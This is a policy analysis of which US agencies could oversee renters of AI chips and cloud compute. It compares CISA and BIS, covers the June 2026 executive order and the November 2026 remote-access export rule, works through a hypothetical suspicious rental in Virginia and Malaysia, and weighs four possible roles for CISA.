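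The agency is also short of senior AI expertise. Its chief AI officer left in 2025, and by the spring of 2026 CISA had not replaced her. CISA would need AI expertise to set a threshold and to check what customers report about their training runs. Andersen has said that AI will change the minimum skills CISA looks for, so some of the new recruits may help. Recruits with AI skills would probably be expensive, because cloud companies and AI developers want the same people.

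Tracing a company's real owners through several countries and following its payments were never a large part of CISA's work. Financial investigators at the Treasury and export enforcement agents at BIS do that. The cuts did not cause this shortage of skills, and the hiring drive may not fix it, since the White House has said only that the drive will fill mission-critical roles. CISA would have to recruit investigators or borrow them from those agencies, and many of them would need security clearances before they could compare a customer's name with classified intelligence.

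## Who was given AI and compute duties in 2026

In 2026 the White House twice decided which agencies would handle the dangers of advanced AI. In June, Trump divided the government's work on powerful models among agencies and gave CISA a part in most of it. In November, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' use of AI chips rented abroad. Of the American rules in force, this one comes closest to customer verification, and CISA has no part in running it.

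### The June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had invited AI executives to a signing ceremony in May for an almost identical draft, then abruptly postponed it. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a comparison of the two versions by the lobbying firm BGR, the May draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a powerful new model before other partners received it, while some in the industry wanted 14. The signed order reduced the period to 30 days and added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

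*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) divided the main tasks as shown in the table.

| Task | Who leads | CISA's part |
|---|---|---|
| Directives on defending civilian agencies' systems | CISA, for DHS | Writes and issues them |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | Advises |
| Finding grant money for AI tools that detect flaws | White House budget office | Helps |
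| Classified benchmark of models' hacking ability | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Joint lead |
| Deciding which models are "covered frontier models" | Director of the NSA | Advises |
| Voluntary early access to those models | Treasury, the NSA and CISA | Joint lead |

CISA's task was close to its existing work. It had 30 days to issue directives that would speed up the defense of civilian agencies and expand their AI-based security tools. It also had to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get such tools, including powerful models where appropriate.

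A developer can ask the government whether a new model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. Officials measure the model's hacking ability against a classified benchmark, and the NSA's director decides after consulting CISA's director and several others. If the model counts, the developer can let the government use it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can find weaknesses in their systems before criminals have the same tool. The developer can decline to take part at any stage.

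The order doesn't explain why the NSA gets the deciding vote. It is probably because the NSA hacks foreign networks, so it can judge how useful a model would be to a hacker, and its staff routinely handle secrets. The Commerce Department lost influence here too. Its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has traditionally produced the government's AI benchmarks and houses a center that works with AI companies, but NIST now has only a consultative role, according to National Law Review (2026).

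This is some evidence about how the White House would choose an overseer for compute. When it wanted technical judgment about a dangerous capability, it gave the final decision to an intelligence agency instead of the agency that AI companies or cloud providers knew best. But nobody had to find a customer who was hiding, because developers that volunteer their models identify themselves.

Trump also specified that nothing in the order's section on new models authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing them. This stops officials from treating the order as a source of licensing power, though National Law Review slightly overstates it by calling it an explicit prohibition. A customer-verification law would not conflict with it, because it doesn't bind Congress and it concerns models, not the renting of chips. It does show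 the White House's view of compulsory rules in June, which makes the licenses it demanded in November more surprising.

### What the agencies have delivered

CISA issued BOD 26-04, its directive on fixing software flaws, eight days after Trump signed the order, which had set a 30-day limit. CISA had probably been working on the directive for some time, since it seems too detailed to have been drafted in a week. The Treasury set up its clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, in which companies take part voluntarily.

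The benchmark and the early-access framework were due by August 1. It is hard to judge whether the three lead agencies have done that work well, because the benchmark is classified. National Law Review predicted in June that many questions would not be answered publicly even after the deadline.

CISA's most visible contribution came from its power to direct other federal agencies. Trump's order gave it no new power over companies and no new money, since all the work was subject to what Congress had already provided.

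### The November rule on rented chips

BIS published its remote access rule on November 19, 2026, and it took effect that day. The rule is meant to stop companies from China and other restricted countries from renting advanced chips that they cannot buy. The restricted countries are Macau and more than twenty countries under American arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

BIS does this through the companies that sell the chips. Suppose a supplier wants to ship servers to a data center in Japan. National Law Review explains that the supplier has to obtain records of the data center's checks on its own customers, including whether anybody in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. The supplier needs a license from BIS if it knows that the data center will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate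 parent in a restricted country. "Knowledge" includes being aware of a high probability that this will happen.

If the data center won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation unless the supplier can resolve the doubt before shipping. This is a useful way to get information from a foreign company that BIS could not easily compel, since a data center that refuses may not get its chips.

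The duty continues after the sale. If the Japanese data center takes on a large Chinese customer two years later, it needs its own license, even if a previous owner imported the chips. Data centers that were already serving such customers have until February 17, 2027, 90 days from publication, to get a license.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), BIS's measure of a chip's computing power. BIS calculates TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip can do each second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do nearly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 15,832. National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s, or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s, would cross the threshold.

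At full speed on 16-bit numbers, a cluster of that size would do about 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second and would need more than four years to reach the 10^26 operations in Biden's AI order. BIS is therefore interested in much smaller renters than Biden was, depending on who owns them. It also adds up the computing power that restricted companies get across linked data centers, meaning sites that share work as a single system. But a company that rented 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators might stay below the threshold at each one.

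As an exception, a supplier needs no license if the restricted company uses the chips only to recommend products or content, as online shops and social networks do, and the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS seems to contradict this in its introduction to the rule, where it gives operators serving such systems 90 days before they too need a license.

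### Who wrote it, and on what authority

BIS announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The document still went out in the name of Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS. UA.News' *US restricts Chinese firms' remote access to AI chips*, relaying the South China Morning Post's reporting, says Christopher Padilla, a former senior Commerce official, called BIS's attempt to distance itself from the rule unprecedented and saw a possible breakdown in how the government coordinates export controls.

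The dispute had been public for days. Unnamed sources said Trump had approved curbs on Nvidia's sales to China three times while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick stalled (Caputo and Curi, 2026, *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained that his deputy had pushed for months to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the government suspects of sending Nvidia chips to China. "Commerce has the pen," he said (Financial Express, *Why is US Treasury secy Bessent criticising Commerce chief Lutnick*). Megaspeed has said there is no evidence that it shipped chips there illegally. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed to avoid a quarrel with China.

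Bessent's remark helps explain how the government chooses an agency. The Treasury was willing to write a 132-page rule, but BIS had to issue it because Commerce holds the legal power over exports. CISA has no comparable power, so if the White House had wanted CISA to police rented chips last autumn, it would first have had to find a legal basis.

The legal basis for BIS's rule is uncertain. BIS issued it under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which covers exports of goods, software and technology, and for years it had told companies that selling computing power was not an export. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, and that the bill has not become law. A company could reasonably ask why BIS supported the bill if it already had that authority.

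BIS also argues that part of the ban dates from October 2023, when it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China or Macau. It now reads those words as covering a data center where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power. A National Law Review article was sarcastic about this argument, with some reason, because the government had said in 2025 that it would not enforce limits on renting chips to Chinese customers.

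A quick court ruling is unlikely. The 2018 act exempts BIS's export work from the usual procedures for challenging a federal rule, so the question may not reach a judge until BIS tries to punish someone. Until then, most companies will probably comply, because their lawyers are unlikely to advise them to become the test case.

### BIS and CISA on the seven tests

| Test | BIS | CISA |
|---|---|---|
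| Legal power over cloud providers | Licenses for exported chips; disputed power over renting them out | Only over federal agencies' cloud accounts, and through FedRAMP |
| Access to customer information | Through chip sellers, data centers' records and license applications | Names of owners of vulnerable devices |
| Ability to finish a rule | Can skip public comment; other departments wrote the latest rule | CIRCIA rule more than a year late |
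| Enforcement | Large fines and criminal cases, but little recent use of its blacklist | Subpoenas and court referrals, and no fines for companies now |
| Staff and money | Several hundred people | A little over 2,300 people, about 1,000 fewer than in January 2025 |
| Safekeeping of records | Hackers broke into its network in 2006 | Hackers broke into its chemical files in 2024 |
| Companies' cooperation | Companies deal with it through lawyers | Some companies call it voluntarily, though contacts have weakened |

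BIS has a clear lead on legal power and speed. The 2018 act let it impose the November rule without asking for comments first (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). BIS will accept comments until January 19, 2027, while the rule is in force. But the ability to act quickly did not help when Commerce's leaders preferred to wait, and Commerce left its January 2024 cloud proposal unfinished.

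BIS also has more practice at asking who owns a company. Since November 2023, its license rules for advanced chips have depended on where a company's ultimate parent has its headquarters. On May 31, 2026, BIS confirmed that these rules apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). For some chips that it allows companies to sell to China, BIS also requires the recipient to screen its customers and block unauthorized remote use, under terms published in the Federal Register. CISA's subpoenas cover only the account holder's name and address. Neither agency receives a regular list of who rents what. BIS relies on chip sellers to ask data centers about their customers, and on the data centers to have asked those customers.

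BIS should be far ahead of CISA on enforcement. Export violators can be fined twice the value of a deal, and people who break the rules willfully can go to prison. In 2023 BIS fined Seagate $300 million for selling hard drives to Huawei, far more than CISA ever demanded from a chemical plant.

Its recent record is much weaker. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* found that Commerce had added no company to the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign buyers, since October 9, 2025. It last went a full year without an addition in 2008. One former employee said that BIS officers had found suspicious activity at Southeast Asian sites where Nvidia chips had been delivered, and that their superiors did nothing. The four former officials spoke to CBS anonymously and may have grievances, but anyone can check the Entity List for the gap in additions.

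CBS also cites an estimate by Epoch, a research group, that smugglers took between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The range is too wide to show much about how well BIS was doing, though even the low figure is large. But in one important case, BIS began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and referred the matter to the Justice Department.

Trade policy probably explains some of this. In November 2025, as part of a truce with China, the government suspended for a year a new rule that extended the Entity List to the majority-owned subsidiaries of companies on it. Commerce promotes American exports as well as restricting them, and on the day BIS released the remote-access rule, Trump described selling less advanced chips as "a good thing, not a bad thing", according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. DHS has no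 exports to promote, which is a real but not decisive argument for giving the job to CISA. A DHS secretary can be just as unhelpful, and DHS closed the Cyber Safety Review Board and the industry councils within two months in 2025.

Neither agency has spare staff. BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2024, less than a tenth of CISA's. According to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, a single BIS officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia as recently as 2025. Both parties in Congress have objected to proposed cuts at the bureau, according to an undated Washington Trade & Tariff Letter story, *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. The November rule will add to the bureau's work because BIS has promised to review license applications case by case. Every data center that already serves a large restricted customer needs an answer by February. If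 BIS falls behind, those data centers must drop those customers or break the rule.

The rule shows how companies cooperate with an agency that can punish them. BIS encourages any company that may have broken the older restriction to report itself, but Katten advises its clients to speak to a lawyer first. That advice is sensible, and it causes the kind of delay that CISA's supporters fear if CISA starts fining cloud providers. BIS can tolerate the delay because it doesn't depend on data center operators calling it during an attack.

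The Treasury may be a stronger rival to CISA than BIS is. It leads the clearinghouse, shares the lead on frontier models and wrote the chip rule. It also runs the two American programs most like customer verification, which collect banks' reports on suspicious customers and enforce sanctions against named people and companies. However, in March 2025 it exempted American companies from the national register of companies' real owners that it had opened in January 2024, so the register would not reveal who is behind a Delaware front company.

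### Customers the rule leaves out

The November rule depends entirely on who the customer is. Nobody has to report how large a training run is or what the model can do. A company with no ties to a restricted country, such as a European developer, a wealthy individual's private laboratory or an American start-up, can therefore rent any number of chips without BIS learning of it, even to train a model that could write highly effective malware.

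The rule also leaves out data centers in the United States, which matters more for CISA. Chips in a Virginia data center have not been exported. National Law Review concludes that the text does not cover computing power rented from an American facility, even if the customer is Chinese. A Chinese-owned developer that loses its access in Malaysia could apply to an American provider instead. The large providers screen their customers and might refuse, but no new license rule would stop the developer. Commerce's 2024 proposal would have required the provider to verify the developer and report a large training run.

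WilmerHale notes that BIS made no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft may therefore have to check customers more closely in Tokyo or Frankfurt than in Virginia. They could use one procedure everywhere. That would give the government some of what it wanted in 2024 without a new law, but officials would not receive the results of the checks.

Commerce could close part of the gap by finalizing the rule it proposed in 2024 for foreign customers of American cloud providers. Purely American customers would remain outside both schemes, and in 2026 the government did not assign BIS, CISA or any other body to oversee them.

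### The Super Intelligence Force

The division of work may change again. On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI, which BIS also used in the chip rule. The Force has 120 days to report, so its recommendations will probably arrive in early 2027.

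Clayton ran the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how to make companies disclose information they would rather keep private. His present job gives him access to intelligence that might expose a front company. Trump turned to the intelligence agencies for leadership on AI, as he had with the NSA in June. Clayton's group could still recommend CISA for some of the work, but even during the autumn dispute over chips, Trump had BIS issue the rule.

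## One suspicious customer: what CISA could do today and what role it could be given

Suppose that in December 2026 a six-week-old company rents 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days. It uses a mail-forwarding address, pays in advance and won't say who owns it. A broker who helped arrange the deal finds this odd and emails CISA the names of the company and the cloud provider. Without the broker's email, CISA would probably never hear of the rental, because it receives no list of large customers.

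### How much computing power this is

BIS rates an H100 at 15,832 units of total processing performance (TPP), so 1,000 of them total about 15.8 million. That is nearly a third above the 12 million at which the November rule starts to apply to companies with Chinese parents. WilmerHale considers the 12 million threshold notably low because the Biden administration's unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have let a company export more than twice as much without a license.

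Together the chips can do about 9.9 × 10^17 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so in 60 days (about 5.2 million seconds) at full speed they would do 5.1 × 10^24 operations. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another. If they ran at 40 percent of full speed, the total would be about 2 × 10^24.

That is roughly six times what OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, but only 2 percent of the 10^26-operation threshold in Biden's AI order. At this rate the company would need about eight years to reach the threshold, and an overseer that collected reports only on runs above it would never learn of this customer. Yet 1,000 chips are plenty for adapting a strong model that someone else has published, or for running many copies of one in a hacking campaign.

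At $2 an hour per chip, the rental would cost about $2.9 million. A large provider might not look twice at it.

### In Virginia, with no foreign owner in sight

Say the chips are in Virginia, the company is registered in Delaware, and nobody has found a link to another country.

CISA would probably start by asking the cloud provider about the customer. A provider that belongs to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative would talk to CISA, and could then examine the account itself and close it if the customer had broken the provider's terms. The provider generally couldn't give CISA the customer's records, because the Stored Communications Act forbids it to disclose them voluntarily. CISA could also write to the customer, which could ignore the letter.

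A binding operational directive would not help, because it applies only to federal agencies and the systems that hold their data, and no agency's data is on these chips.

CISA can use its device subpoena only after finding a security flaw, and it may not find one in a training cluster. Suppose it found a flaw in every server and could show a link to critical infrastructure. H100s usually come eight to a server, so there would be 125 servers, and at 20 devices per subpoena CISA would need seven subpoenas. These would give it the company's name and address, which the broker had already supplied. CISA would then have to notify the company within seven days, with most of the rental still to run.

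CIRCIA's incident-reporting rule is not yet in force. Once it is, it will help only if somebody breaks into the company or the provider, or if the company attacks an organization that has to report. If the company attacked a hospital, for example, the hospital's report might include an internet address belonging to the provider. That would be the first information CISA received from anyone but the broker, and it would come only after the attack.

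CISA's remaining option is to forward the broker's email to the FBI, but renting chips through a company with secretive owners isn't a crime. The FBI could make some inquiries, and if it found grounds for a criminal investigation, it could subpoena the payment details that CISA can't get. One odd email is unlikely to lead to such an investigation.

BIS could do little more, because its November rule leaves out data centers in the United States. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates the view that renting out computing power is not an export to 2009. The November rule narrows that view but doesn't abandon it, so the rental would probably stay lawful even if BIS traced the company to a parent in China. The rule also removed the Biden-era export control on model weights, the National Law Review notes, so the company could more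 easily take its finished model home. BIS would have a stronger legal basis to act if it learned that the company was a front for Chinese military intelligence, because older export rules forbid Americans to support such intelligence services wherever the chips are.

The rule that Commerce proposed in 2024 but has not finished would have done better here. This run is too small to require a report on AI training at Biden's threshold, but the provider would have had to establish, before opening the account, whether the company and all its owners were American. A customer that refused to name its owners should have failed that check, though one that named a plausible American as its owner would probably have passed.

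### In Malaysia, with a parent in China

In another version of this case, the chips are in a Malaysian data center run by a local operator, and the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen.

CISA's own tools are weaker here. The operator does not have to answer CISA's questions, though CISA could ask its Malaysian counterpart to make inquiries. A directive would apply to the operator's systems only if they held an American agency's data. The subpoena power covers devices related to critical infrastructure, which in American law means infrastructure vital to the United States. A federal court would also have trouble enforcing a subpoena against a Malaysian company. CIRCIA would not normally cover the operator, though it might if Amazon or Microsoft ran the data center, and again only for break-ins.

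Referral is much more useful in this case, because the operator may be breaking a BIS rule. CISA could forward the broker's email the same day, but not a name it had obtained by subpoena.

The operator needs a license before it provides 15.8 million TPP to a Chinese-owned customer. BIS can also write to individual chip suppliers to require a license for certain customers or destinations, a power that WilmerHale lists among the rule's new features. This may be the quickest way to put pressure on the operator, which will not want its suppliers to receive such a letter if it expects to buy more chips. The fine for an export violation can be twice the value of the deal, or about $5.8 million here.

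BIS will also know more about data centers than about their customers, because the reporting requirements for chip suppliers and data centers don't identify who rents the chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that advanced chips now need a license to enter Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil whatever their use, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Suppliers that use this exception must send BIS a monthly report with the buyer, its ultimate parent, and the type and number of chips. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

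BIS depends on the operator's checks for that, and the company is hiding its owners. Under the rule, this secrecy works against the company to some extent, because an operator that can't answer its supplier's questions may not get more chips. WilmerHale adds that suppliers may have to check whether an otherwise acceptable customer is training models for a restricted company. But a supplier with no further shipments planned has little reason to ask, and a false owner with good paperwork could pass every check.

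If the rental had begun on November 18, the day before the rule took effect, it would end on January 17. Operators already serving such customers have until February 17 to get a license, so the company could finish its work a month before the operator needed one. BIS could act only if the company was using more than half of the data center's computing power, which BIS claims has been illegal since 2023.

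### What each role would require

CISA therefore does little more than pass information along in both cases. Congress or the president could give it a larger role, and the table lists four options with rough estimates of the staff each would need.

| Role for CISA | Legal power needed | CISA staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lead regulator | A new law with powers to demand reports, audit and fine | 50 to 120 |
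| Receiver of reports that another agency collects | A final Commerce rule that allows sharing, or a new law if American customers are included | About 10 |
| Technical adviser on cloud systems and abuse | Probably none | About 5 |
| No role | None for CISA | 0 |

A new law has become more likely. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Members of both parties are pushing for stricter chip controls in the year-end defense bill. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI because they want to protect their jurisdictions. Their concern for jurisdiction could affect which agency Congress chooses, because the homeland security committees oversee CISA and would have more reason to pick it than the committees that deal with Commerce.

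### Lead regulator

No published proposal appears to name CISA as the lead overseer of cloud customers. The closest is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, drafted in July. It would have DHS, acting through CISA's director, require large AI companies to maintain the ability to shut down their models. CISA could subpoena documents and testimony, conduct inspections, and fine a company up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

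Lieu's bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing to develop. It would not cover a provider that only rented out chips, and the company in the example is spending about 3 percent of the $100 million threshold. The bill comes close to customer oversight in one provision, which would require AI companies to be able to suspend any account that DHS identified as posing a risk. The bill gives no reason for choosing CISA.

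To oversee cloud customers, CISA would need similar powers over cloud providers. Congress would also have to require providers to report large rentals and make an exception to the Stored Communications Act for information about customers' owners and usage. Congress could set the reporting threshold by the number of chips, because a rule that counted only very large training runs would miss the company in the example.

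The staff estimate has two sources. One is the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a bill by Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and three other senators that expired with that Congress. It would have created an office in the Commerce Department to oversee advanced models, chips and cloud services, and the office could have hired up to 50 specialists outside the normal civil service rules. The whole office might have been larger, since the cap covered only those special hires, but it would also have done work that a cloud regulator wouldn't, such as reviewing models before release. An office for the 25 or so core providers might need about 50 people.

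The other source is CISA's chemical security work, which still had 214 staff after the law lapsed, or one for every 15 sites it had regulated. At that ratio, covering all 1,837 companies in BIS's higher estimate would take about 120 people. Both figures could easily be too low, because a cloud provider has far more activity to oversee than a fertilizer depot.

The Virginia rental provides the best argument for giving CISA the lead. Commerce's emergency powers apply only where there is a foreign interest, so Congress would have to choose an agency to oversee purely American customers anyway. CISA does not promote chip exports, and it will soon collect reports of break-ins from many of the same providers. If an attack came from a rented server, one agency could connect the victim's report with the customer's file.

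However, providers might stop confiding in CISA once it could punish them. That loss would be immediate, while the benefits would take years. Lieu's bill would give CISA 90 days to write its rules, but CISA has been working on the CIRCIA rule for more than four and a half years.

### Receiver of reports

A draft bill that Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, prepared in January 2026 comes closest to this arrangement (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Commerce would make American cloud providers verify their foreign customers. If a customer was associated with a "specified foreign entity", a tax-law term that covers companies controlled from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, among others, the provider would send the verification to CISA and the intelligence agencies. Commerce would consult them on whether the customer was using the service for cyberattacks and, if so,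 would have to ban the customer. Within a year, Commerce and CISA would report to Congress on whether the government could screen such customers in advance.

The draft doesn't explain why CISA should receive the results, but CISA's analysts could help answer the question it gives the agency, whether a customer is carrying out attacks.

Neither rental in the example would reach CISA this way, because the Virginia company has no known foreign link and the operator in Malaysia is not an American provider. The draft would cover a Chinese-owned company that rents in Virginia, the case BIS's November rule leaves out.

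CISA would need few people for this. If it received 1,000 reports a year, spent half a day reading each one and did a further week of work on one in ten, the work would take about 1,000 working days, or four or five people. Doubling that to allow for lawyers and people to run and protect the database gives about ten. Matching names would probably be cheap, since under the chemical program DHS checked roughly 65,000 names a year against the terrorist watch list for about $500,000.

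In this role, when a hospital reported an attack from a rented server, CISA could look up the server's address and see whether the provider had already flagged the customer. Because Commerce would issue the demands and fines, a provider might still be willing to call CISA about a hacker.

With its own copy, CISA would be a second agency holding a sensitive file, and hackers have already broken into its chemical records. A provider might also see little difference between telling CISA and telling Commerce if the two shared everything. CISA could reduce both problems by searching Commerce's file when it was working on a particular case, without keeping a copy.

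### Technical adviser

Most proposals that mention CISA would give it this sort of role. The Romney and Reed bill would have required CISA, DHS and several other agencies to each lend the new Commerce office at least one employee for a year or more. Its findings cited CISA officials among those who had warned that advanced AI could help people develop weapons.

Industry prefers CISA as an adviser for a different reason. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the Commerce Department that good security practices would be more effective against abuse of cloud services than customer verification, and it wanted CISA, NIST, the Justice Department and others to draw them up with companies. The Chamber was also arguing against a verification scheme, which its members would have had to pay for.

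An adviser could also check the work of an agency that both sets a standard and applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that under Trump's June order the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a powerful model and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It recommends that NIST publish the criteria for companies that get early access, in consultation with the NSA and CISA. Similarly, if BIS alone set a compute threshold and judged who had crossed it, it would help to have an adviser who knows how cloud accounts work check both.

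Bills in Congress would strengthen CISA for this work without making it a regulator. In October Representatives Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson reintroduced a bill for a CISA task force to coordinate and advise on AI security, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four more:

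- The SECURE IT Act would put CISA's role as lead for the information technology sector into law. Its sponsor, Andy Ogles, pointed to a recent worldwide Outlook outage as a sign of how far the country relies on shared technology.
- The BRIDGE AI Act would let CISA bring in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, which might ease its shortage of them.
- The ROOT CAUSE Act would create an investigations board at CISA for major cyber and AI incidents, with no power to regulate.
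- The AI INSIGHT Act would have CISA help agencies control the AI agents on their own networks.

About five people could do the advising. Having two people spend two weeks a year on each of 25 providers' abuse programs would take the equivalent of a little over two full-time staff. The others would be one person on loan to Commerce and a couple of analysts who study how customers disguise themselves. CISA could probably start under its existing powers, with an agreement between Homeland Security and Commerce.

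This role would use CISA's knowledge of how hackers behave in the cloud and would do little to reduce trust in the agency. But nobody would have to take its advice. In the example, CISA might have persuaded Commerce to count chips as well as training operations, but if Commerce then left its rule unfinished, as it has since 2024, the company in Virginia would still go unchecked.

### No role

Much of the writing on compute oversight leaves CISA out. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) recommends that Commerce design the scheme, with a dedicated government unit to run and enforce it. The scheme would apply above a threshold of computing power, set to cover the most advanced models and to account for the risk of strengthening a hostile military. Providers would verify customers above the threshold, keep records and report any customer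 that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. A new company with hidden owners would presumably match such a profile, but a rental of 1,000 chips might well fall below the threshold, in which case the provider would not have to check the customer.

In their response to BIS's 2024 proposal, Feldgoise and Dohmen, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also backed the plan to identify customers. They wanted BIS to delay the reporting requirement on AI training until allies had agreed to similar rules, because developers could otherwise switch to foreign providers. BIS would have to lead the talks with allies, since it already negotiates export controls with them.

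Recent bills on AI models favor other agencies too. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act of November 2026 would have Commerce write the rules and the NSA review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that Gottheimer wants more staff and money for CISA so that it can help defend hospitals, water systems and power grids. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* describes another bill, under which developers would deal with the NSA and a board based at NIST would design the tests.

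Gottheimer's division of labor is the best argument for keeping CISA out of compute oversight. The agency has about 1,000 fewer people than in early 2025, and any specialist it assigned to this work would be unavailable to help a hospital under attack. BIS already has power over the Malaysian rental, and Commerce has a complete draft rule that would cover foreign customers in Virginia.

But without CISA, there would still be nobody responsible for the American company in Virginia. BIS staff know export licenses and corporate ownership better than hacking, so when a provider told them that its program for detecting abuse was good enough, they would need someone else to judge the claim.
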